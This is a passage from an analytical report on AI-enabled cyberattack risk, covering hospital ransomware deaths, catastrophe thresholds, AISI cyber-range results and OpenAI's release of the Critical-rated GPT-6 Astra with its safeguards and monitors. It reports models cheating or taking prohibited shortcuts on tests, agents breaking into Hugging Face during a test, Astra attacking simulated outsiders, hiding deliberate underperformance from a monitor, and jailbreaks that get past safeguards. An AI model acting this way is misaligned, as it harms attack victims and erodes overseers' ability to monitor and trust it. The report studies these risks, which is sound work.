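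*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neprash's team estimated 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years. That is about one a month, or one for every two hospitals attacked. The true number is probably higher, since Neprash's study leaves out younger patients and many older ones with private plans. If the 17 potential victims in the GTG-2002 case had all been hospitals like these, and the extortionist had locked their systems, the average would imply eight or nine deaths among Medicare patients.

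Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of cyberattacks on health care. One found that, at hospitals near an attacked one, the share of patients who survived an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5%. But 4.5% could be a single survivor among 22 patients, so a few more survivors would have changed the result a great deal. The review also cites reports that a 2024 attack affecting British pathology services led to 170 cases of patient harm and one confirmed death. In an earlier German case, a woman died after an attack forced her ambulance to go to a more distant hospital. Newspapers blamed the attack, but prosecutors could not establish that the delay had killed her.

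### From $8.5 million to $100 billion

Seventeen demands of $500,000 would have brought the GTG-2002 extortionist $8.5 million, which is small compared with these losses. California's $1 billion threshold is about 118 times that amount. $100 billion is about 11,800 times that amount, and close to the $108 billion in damage that Fortune (2017) attributed to Hurricane Katrina. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

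| Event or line | Amount | Multiple of $8.5 million | Disruption | Known deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-2002, if every demand was $500,000 | $8.5 million | 1 | None reported | None |
| WannaCry, NHS only | £92 million (about $120 million) | 14 | One week | Disputed |
| California's threshold | $1 billion | 118 | | |
| Jaguar Land Rover | About $2.5 billion | 290 | Five weeks without production | None |
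| Change Healthcare, owner's costs | About $3.1 billion | 360 | Weeks to months | None confirmed |
| WannaCry, worldwide | About $4 billion | 470 | Days to weeks | Disputed |
| NotPetya | $10 billion | 1,180 | Months for some victims | None confirmed |
| A $100 billion line | $100 billion | 11,800 | | |

Whether NotPetya, the worst cyberattack on record, was a catastrophe depends on which document one uses. Its damage was ten times California's figure, so it would probably have met the state's definition of a catastrophe if a model had carried it out without human supervision. But the damage was a tenth of $100 billion, the lowest figure that OpenAI could mean by "hundreds of billions".

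The comparison is rough because a ransom demand doesn't measure damage. Change Healthcare's owner spent about 140 times the ransom. At that ratio, the 17 demands, which totaled $8.5 million, would correspond to about $1.2 billion in damage. But the ratio was so high because the attack stopped a business that thousands of others relied on. The extortionist of 2025 carried out 17 separate attacks and left his victims' systems running.

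A theft can pass California's $1 billion line much more easily. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, roughly 176 times the $8.5 million. Yet Bybit stayed open, covered its customers' balances and kept processing withdrawals. Most of the loss was a transfer of wealth from an exchange to a hostile government. That is serious, particularly if the money pays for weapons, but few people would call it a catastrophe. Five weeks without electricity in one large city might cost less than some thefts, but it would be much closer to what people mean by a catastrophe.

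Estimates of losses far above those in the table come only from models. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. The global loss is 350 times the estimate for NotPetya, although the figures are not quite comparable because Lloyd's counted lost economic output. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack* reports a loss of $2.2 trillion for the mildest version of the scenario.

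Lloyd's called the scenario plausible, but The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that it also acknowledged such attacks "have never been seen". Its members sell cyber insurance, so they have a reason to publicise large possible losses. The scenario is useful mainly for indicating how much might be lost if a system everyone depends on stopped for long enough. Lloyd's (2024) later estimated that a hypothetical pandemic would cost $13.6 trillion, nearly four times as much as the cyberattack, not counting the lives lost. This fits Amodei's ranking of cyber below biology.

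### Between access and catastrophe

Attackers break into thousands of organisations every year, and hardly any of these break-ins become national emergencies. To become one, an attack generally has to hit many victims at once, do physical or otherwise lasting damage, and leave the victims unable to recover quickly. Someone also has to want that outcome or be willing to risk it.

AI's largest effect could be on the number of victims. NotPetya and WannaCry spread quickly, but each was a fixed program that worked only where it found certain weaknesses, and the NHS could have protected itself against WannaCry with fairly simple precautions. People directing many AI agents could attack organisations with different weaknesses in the same week. They might not need many victims, though, because thousands of organisations can depend on a single company, as they did on Jaguar Land Rover and Change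 Healthcare. AI that can quickly read public records might help attackers identify such companies.

Speed matters too, because defenders often limit an attack by noticing it early and disconnecting what they can. They would have less time to do this if an intrusion that used to take weeks took hours. A faster attack may reach more victims before anyone raises the alarm, even if it does no more damage to each one.

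Physical damage is harder to cause. The hackers in Ukraine took control of real equipment and still caused only short blackouts. To damage a power station, an attacker has to understand that particular station, including its safety devices and how its staff will respond when something goes wrong. Models can supply general engineering knowledge and may help attackers understand stolen plans. They probably help less with details that nobody has written down, and an attacker usually can't rehearse on the real equipment without the owner noticing. But lasting damage doesn't have to be physical, and destroying a bank's records and all its backups might be worse than breaking its machines.

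AI does less to slow recovery, which depends on spare parts, trained staff, backups and the ability to work by hand. Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours because they could still operate switches by hand. If attackers destroyed several large transformers, replacements might take a year or more to arrive, however capable the attackers' software was. AI may even help defenders rebuild their systems, but a persistent AI agent could attack the same organisation again as soon as it recovered.

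Attackers' motives have probably prevented more disasters than any technical obstacle has. Criminals have little use for a victim who can't pay, spies want to stay hidden, and the states with the best hackers fear retaliation against their own power grids. But AI can increase the number of people able to act on destructive wishes, as Amodei feared it would in biology. Suppose 50 groups could carry out a highly destructive attack, and one capable group in a thousand would want to. The expected number of groups with both the ability and the wish is 0.05. If AI raises the number of capable groups to 5,000 and motives stay the same, the expected number rises to five.

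That calculation assumes that the new groups are like the old ones. They may be worse, because a small gang or a lone extremist has less to lose than a state. An attacker also doesn't have to intend a worldwide disaster to cause one. Whoever released NotPetya seems to have wanted to hurt Ukraine and was careless about everyone else, and the attack cost companies in other countries billions.

The historical record therefore supports the moderate view for attackers like those of the past. It is weaker evidence about a world where many more groups could do the worst damage, because only a few have ever had that ability. Multiplying four small probabilities as if they were independent would also be a mistake, because an attacker who wants destruction will look for victims that many people depend on and that can't recover quickly.

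### Whether small harms should add up

The estimated 69 to 76 hospital deaths would exceed California's threshold of 50 if they had happened in one incident. They were spread over six years and dozens of separate attacks, none of which comes near the threshold. This distinction seems arbitrary from the victims' point of view, since the harm to a patient doesn't depend on how many others died in the same attack. If AI made such attacks ten times as common but no deadlier, the study's estimates would imply about 115 to 127 Medicare deaths a year, but no single incident would count as a catastrophe.

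The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the United States between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. The upper figure is close to the cost of Hurricane Katrina. But 2016 is not generally remembered for a national cyber catastrophe, because the losses were spread across many thefts and disruptions, and most victims recovered.

Ten simultaneous attacks on hospitals in one region could kill many more people than ten spread over a year, because patients can go elsewhere when only one hospital is down. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in almost all the emergency patients whom an attacked hospital lost, and Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already at those neighbouring hospitals. If every hospital in a region went down together, there would be nowhere to send the ambulances. Ghafur and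 colleagues calculated that the NHS would have lost £35 million of activity if WannaCry had infected every trust, but they scaled up the losses of the infected trusts, whose patients could still go elsewhere. They acknowledged that nobody knew what would have happened to the rest of the system.

Whether to add small harms together depends partly on how the total will be used. A government deciding how much to spend on hospital security, or a company deciding whether a model does more harm than good, should count every death and every dollar. The relevant total is the extra harm that AI causes, since much of the $57 billion to $109 billion would be lost to criminals even without AI. But if a rule for halting a model's development is meant to prevent events from which a society can't easily recover, a long series of recoverable losses is a weak reason to invoke it. Those losses may still justify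 better safeguards.

AI could also make it harder to decide what counts as a single incident. WannaCry infected 200,000 computers, and people count it as one attack because one program infected them all. If a hundred gangs used the same public AI platform to attack a hundred hospitals in the same week, the attacks might be legally separate even though all the hospitals would be turning patients away at once.

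## What models achieve in controlled tests

The record of attacks covers only what attackers wanted to do and could do with the models they had. Testers can tell a stronger model to attack a target and measure how far it gets. Much of the public evidence of this kind comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release.

### What a cyber range measures

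The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden string of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion may take dozens of steps across many computers. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence safely. AISI uses ranges to measure whether a model can plan a long attack, link the steps and recover when something fails.

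A long attack is much harder than any of its steps. Suppose that a model completes each step with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that a single failure ends the attack. The chance of completing all *n* steps is then:

chance of completing the attack = *p*ⁿ

A model with a 73% chance of success at each step would complete 32 steps in a row about once in 24,000 attempts. At 96.3% per step it would succeed three times in ten, and at 98.4% six times in ten. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models can go back and try another way. But they help explain why a small gain in reliability can turn a model that hardly ever finishes a range into one that usually does.

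AISI also estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the longest task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, at 80% reliability, and newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

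### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI planted a route for models to find and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's results were still improving when runs reached AISI's spending limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score.

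AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it was given access. The test range had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

Cooling Tower, a seven-step range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both failed it at first, but The Decoder reported that they got stuck on the ordinary computer network before reaching the control system. Their failures were therefore poor evidence that models couldn't handle industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Last Ones, in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

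With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result matters more for assessing catastrophic danger because it shows that a model can carry an attack through to simulated industrial controls without help. Doing lasting damage at a real plant would still take detailed knowledge of that plant.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed its design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published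 on 1 December. AISI gave the models only the objective, and they had to find weaknesses the designers had not intended.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time, a bigger budget or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it. A fair comparison would use the time skilled people take to break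 into the same network.

GPT-6.2 Astra beat a hardened network in all 12 runs. This is a strong result, but a model that failed one run in five would still have about a 7% chance of achieving it. All the runs were also against the same network, which makes them weaker evidence than 12 successes against different networks.

The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had never seen models do in its ranges. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling this "original and experimental security research". Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the range to last much longer.

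### What made Zero Energy easier than a real network

The range had automated security software but no people or AI systems watching for and responding to intruders. In a real company, somebody might have noticed the attack and disconnected the affected machines, though the median run took 15 hours and could finish outside working hours, between Friday evening and Saturday morning. AISI therefore could not show whether the models would avoid detection, keep their access or cause harm on a live network.

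A misconfiguration also let the models reach some internal systems from the start, putting them closer to the goal than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI treated the result as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network. The next version of the range will have separate starting points outside and inside the network.

Zorz (2026) lists further limits in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off one protective feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems had no security updates from September 2026 onwards, although GPT-6.2 Astra was tested in November. Many real organisations are no more up to date, but a central bank should be. The network was also smaller than most, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that companies accumulate. The smaller size could have made the test easier or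 harder, since a larger network offers more ways in but takes longer to search.

AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026), in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, stresses that it disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what members of the public could do with them. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure capability, particularly if someone might steal the model. How much less the public could do depends on how well the safeguards hold. AISI's researchers took six hours to find a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get round safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

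Other limits may have made the models look weaker than they are. A larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could have improved the results, and AISI described its findings as a lower bound.

The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which Peter Haigh argued that frontier models' progress had changed the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the post's warning against treating the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation". But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fell short of its security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, though detection helps only if defenders react in time.

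The result is strong evidence that models can get through a small, fairly well-protected network on their own, but only weak evidence of how often they would succeed against a large organisation with a good security team.

### Tests on real software

Tests on simulated networks don't show whether a model can find new flaws in products people use. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of frontier models, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware in which the testers had planted no flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%.

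GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that the older model had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the products' developers. One was in a common web browser, but the testers had turned off an important layer of its protection, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over the browser with its normal settings.

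Irregular grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

| Grade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty were not very reliable in the middle grades. The zero score in the top grade is more informative, because it agrees with Irregular's overall finding that the model did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Even so, Irregular concluded that people could use the model to put real systems at meaningful risk.

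In a separate set of exercises, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at evasion 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If evasion has stalled while the ability to find flaws has doubled, defenders who watch their networks have a better chance than the Zero Energy result suggests. But one set of exercises can't establish that evasion has stalled, and the tests may not cover the ways the newer model improved.

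High scores on hacking tests may also overstate a model's ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. A model may have seen older flaws in its training data, so the newer version probably gives a better idea of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

AISI tested five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on capture-the-flag challenges, and all five tried shortcuts or prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model that takes a shortcut may lack the skill the challenge was meant to measure, but finding an unexpected way in is also much of what hackers do.

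### Plans for attacking power and water systems

Frenos, another security company, tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. It gave them information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach a particular objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported in October that three of the ten succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts.

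The rest did much worse. Three other models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%. Oddly, the foreign open-weight model beat three supposedly stronger ones. Some models may have refused to help, or general ability may not predict this particular skill well. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't compare these results with those from other tests.

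The models only wrote plans, which nobody carried out. A plan that is correct on paper can still fail because a valve sticks or an operator notices something strange. However, Frenos used fairly simple supporting software, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thought better software could have raised the scores. Sabin also notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service, and an attacker's lack of skill is less reassuring at a waterworks than in an office network.

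### The results against the thresholds

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High but could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. The Zero Energy results were consistent with these assessments. Sol failed every run, while both Astra models solved every run they completed.

AISI thought its results supported the Critical rating that OpenAI gave the Astra models, especially under the clause about devising and carrying out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets. Zero Energy is good evidence for most of that clause, because the models had only a high-level goal, worked without human help and did original research. It is weaker evidence for the "from start to finish" part, because the models could skip some of the work of getting in due to the misconfiguration.

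The word "hardened" is also a problem because AISI and Irregular may apply different standards, which OpenAI's wording allows. AISI uses the word for a network with outdated software and no security team, while Irregular found no success against "fully hardened" targets.

The evidence is less complete for OpenAI's other clause, which requires working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems. GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in real, widely used software, but Irregular's tests don't establish that it could do this across many hardened systems, and most of the Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved.

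None of the tests can show that a model meets an outcome threshold such as California's, because simulations cause no deaths or financial losses. Cooling Tower and the Frenos plans concern infrastructure, but AISI and Frenos measured whether models could complete or plan an attack, not how much damage it would do. When the UK government released AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI, it stressed that controlled tests did not assess real-world risks.

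### Why tests and real attacks can point in different directions

In November 2026, the NCSC wrote that recent AI-assisted attacks had exploited no new weaknesses. That month, AISI observed a model doing original security research. These findings are compatible, partly because most attackers did not have that model without its safeguards. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an open-weight equivalent might appear between March and May 2027. The NCSC expected open-weight models to reach comparable cyber abilities sometime in 2027.

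Attackers also have little reason to use their best methods on easy targets. A gang that can enter a clinic through a flaw whose patch came out two years ago gains nothing by using a zero-day, and could lose the zero-day if investigators find it. The record of attacks may therefore understate what attackers could do if they had to.

The cost of an attack is unlikely to deter attackers. Suppose an attacker spends $168 on each attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, and only one in 100 attempts against real companies succeeds. Each break-in would cost $16,800, less than a quarter of the lowest ransom that the extortionist of 2025 demanded. If only one in 10,000 attempts succeeded, each break-in would cost $1.68 million, and most extortion would be unprofitable. Nobody has published a success rate for these models against real companies, and that figure would be more useful than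 another cyber range score.

Tests can also overstate the danger. Companies have staff who respond to intruders, and software makers use the same models to find and fix flaws. A test usually ends when the model reaches its goal. A criminal would still have to get paid and avoid arrest, and someone who wants to cause a catastrophe would still have to turn access into lasting damage.

For the autonomy reading, the tests show that a model can carry out a long attack unaided, at least in a small network without defenders. They don't show that it would attack without being told to, because testers instructed it to. Zero Energy also ran without internet access, so the models couldn't reach outside computers. Martin reported that models from four companies had reached real systems during evaluations that summer, mostly by basic methods.

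AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so testing for this uplift would take a different experiment. An expert might finish Zero Energy sooner with a model's help, but would perhaps have succeeded without it. A beginner who could only type the objective might go from no chance of success to the model's own success rate, and there are far more beginners than experts.

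## The first model placed in OpenAI's Critical cyber category

OpenAI created the Critical level for models that could let a single attacker cause a catastrophe. In September 2026 it decided that one of its models had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model. Three months later, customers were still using the model and no catastrophe had occurred. Whether this supports the moderate view depends on why none occurred.

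### From High to Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It later gave the same rating to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with extra training in security work. In early August, internal tests of Astra, a model still in development, showed such a large improvement that the company could not rule out Critical abilities. OpenAI reached this conclusion on the evening of 6 August and announced it the next day.

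The rating was only one reason for the delay that followed. OpenAI had also paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a hacking test. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model would go first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defenders, and within days to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers.

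OpenAI later released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High rather than Critical. A week after their release on 22 September, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that GPT-6.1 was likely to be late. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November. Developers pay $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model reads and $40 per million it writes, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

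### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's best evidence comes from tests that its own security experts supervised. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes two. The experts gave Astra hardened versions of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and told it to find unknown flaws and use them to take control. They watched for danger and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

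Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

These results fit the Critical clause about zero-days fairly well, except for the word "many", because they cover only two products, though both were of a kind that a great many organisations depend on. Astra also had the products' source code, the human-readable text of a program, which attackers often lack. That advantage may matter less than it seems, because in a separate test where models had to work out what programs did without the source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

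In another internal test, OpenAI built 22 challenges around software similar to what it uses to contain its own models. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved one.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, remembered a different one and used that instead. On the version with newer flaws, Astra's success rate was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI's September figures. The 39% that noze reported may reflect different scoring. Astra also found and used two zero-days that the testers had not known about.

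OpenAI describes both the browser and the operating system as hardened, which is difficult to reconcile with Irregular's results unless OpenAI and Irregular use the word differently.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber helped the company find three critical flaws in a popular database and more than 400 flaws in the core of an operating system that could give an attacker greater control. OpenAI still rated that model High, so finding even hundreds of zero-days was not enough for a Critical rating. Astra's main advance seems to have been doing the whole job alone, from searching for flaws to producing a working attack on a well-defended product.

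### The safeguards

OpenAI planned for two dangers. Someone might use Astra for an attack, or Astra might do something harmful nobody had asked for. OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios included an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. Other programs scan conversations and can block an answer before the user sees it. If an account looks risky, OpenAI can ban the user or make the model refuse more requests. To guard against unrequested actions, a monitor checks Astra's written reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task.

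Layers like these matter because no single one is reliable. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the hacking requests in OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. That would be far too many if refusals were the only protection. If each attempt has a chance *q* of getting past every layer, and attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

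Suppose, for illustration, that the other layers catch 99% of what gets past the refusals, so that *q* is 0.085%. The chance of at least one success is then less than 1% in ten attempts and 57% in 1,000. Banning accounts early may therefore help as much as a better filter. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, because a jailbreak that works once will often work again.

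OpenAI's automated search found some new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company then added protections against them. Four private testing firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. That is encouraging, but AISI defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards in only six hours, and OpenAI thinks any model of this type probably has some jailbreaks.

### Who gets which abilities

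Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that frontier models often refused requests from many defenders, since defensive work often resembles an attack. For example, a defender may need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous. OpenAI responded by relaxing the safeguards for people it had vetted.

| Access | Who can get it | Model | What it allows |
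| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Paying users and developers | Astra with all safeguards | Code review and patching, but only 2.4% of requests for test exploits |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Astra with safeguards adjusted for defence | Finding and patching flaws, and 92% of requests for test exploits |
| Daybreak Red | Approved security researchers | GPT-5.6-Cyber, rated High | 95% of advanced requests, including exploit development |

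Fortune (2026) reported at launch that only certain partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Even in Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber nearly always completed. The people with the fewest restrictions were therefore using GPT-5.6-Cyber, the weaker model, at least when OpenAI set up the programme in August.

When approved defenders use the model, protection against misuse depends less on what the model refuses than on whether OpenAI has approved the right people. OpenAI checks their identities, monitors their use and requires individuals to log in with a physical security key. The key guards against criminals who can't pass the checks themselves and try to steal an approved user's account.

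OpenAI also set aside $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak for defenders with little money, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reports that nearly 130 companies had backed an OpenAI-led effort to strengthen cyber defence.

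### Why OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable

OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and that defenders needed such models before attackers got them. The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation after reading an internal report on the safeguards, and the company's leadership approved the release. OpenAI published only a summary of the report, since the full version could help attackers. This is a fair reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders can't check the most important step in the argument.

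The case is stronger for misuse than for actions that nobody requested. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking tasks in which it could cheat by attacking the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs, but Astra never did. Results from AISI were less reassuring. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated challenges in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited internet access.

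Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved differently with real outsiders. Its good results are uncertain for the same reason. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

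The monitor also has weaknesses. It runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to deliberately underperform and hide it, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases in one test and none in another. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in some tests, catching every attack on the surrounding test system. OpenAI saw most of this evasion only after telling Astra to evade, so the results are better evidence of Astra's abilities than of its tendencies.

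### On sale for three months without a catastrophe

OpenAI's Critical threshold, like any capability threshold, marks what a model can do and doesn't predict that a catastrophe will happen. OpenAI also measured the model's capability with the production safeguards off. A Critical model could therefore go on sale without a catastrophe following, though this doesn't explain why none did.

The most obvious explanation for the lack of a catastrophic attack is that too little time has passed. By 5 December, GPT-6 Astra had been out for 93 days and GPT-6.2 Astra for 18. Suppose Astra's release had created a 10% chance each year of a catastrophic attack, which most people would find alarming. There would still be about a 97% chance of three months without one. Even if the risk were 50% a year, the chance would be 84%. The lack of an attack in autumn 2026 is therefore almost no evidence that the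 risk is small.

Some of what attackers did in that time may also remain undetected. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* cites research by the think tank RAND that zero-day exploits have historically stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after someone privately found them. A state that got a good one in October might therefore save it for a war instead of using it right away.

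Safeguards may also have helped. Refusal rates rose, and the attacks that the NCSC saw that autumn used no new weaknesses, as one would expect if criminals could not get Astra to find any. But criminals may not have tried, because old weaknesses still worked. Data on how many people tried to misuse Astra and how far they got would be more informative.

The evidence on whether attackers are slow to adapt is mixed. RUSI's commentary points out that tools for automating hacking became common in the 2000s and became standard for both attackers and defenders, who still needed skill. But by November 2026, criminals and states were using the AI hacking platform released that July to breach government agencies. Attackers seem to adopt cheap and easy tools within months, but they may take longer to build a complicated operation around a model that keeps refusing to help.

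OpenAI may also have set the threshold too low. Compromising two hardened products in a laboratory, with the source code supplied, is far from causing a national blackout, and Astra failed most of Irregular's harder challenges. If Critical was supposed to mean that a catastrophe becomes likely as soon as the model goes on sale, the threshold was too low. But a threshold that triggers a halt has to be set below the point of danger, and a few weeks' delay from a false alarm does much less harm than missing a real danger.

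The definition of the threshold and the short time since release are enough to explain why the months since have been quiet, but neither shows that Astra is safe. Seeing what happens when people have an equally capable model without safeguards would help distinguish the effect of the safeguards from a threshold that was too low. Open-weight developers may release such a model before long.

### Anthropic's narrower release of Mythos Preview

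In April 2026, Anthropic instead kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale and shared it with selected organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws. RUSI's commentary reports that the model helped identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser alone, though nobody disclosed how severe they were. Earlier tests with a Claude Opus model had found 22, 14 of them high-severity.

Anthropic had no voluntary cyber threshold and withheld its model, while OpenAI had one, found that Astra had crossed it, and sold the model anyway. OpenAI also said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The decision to release a model evidently depends not only on a threshold but also on how far a company trusts its safeguards and, perhaps, on what its competitors are doing.

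If a company restricts a model to a few dozen known organisations, they will make far fewer attempts to get round the safeguards than millions of customers would, and the company can investigate each one. The main remaining risks are theft and misuse by insiders. Theft is a real concern because a criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model.

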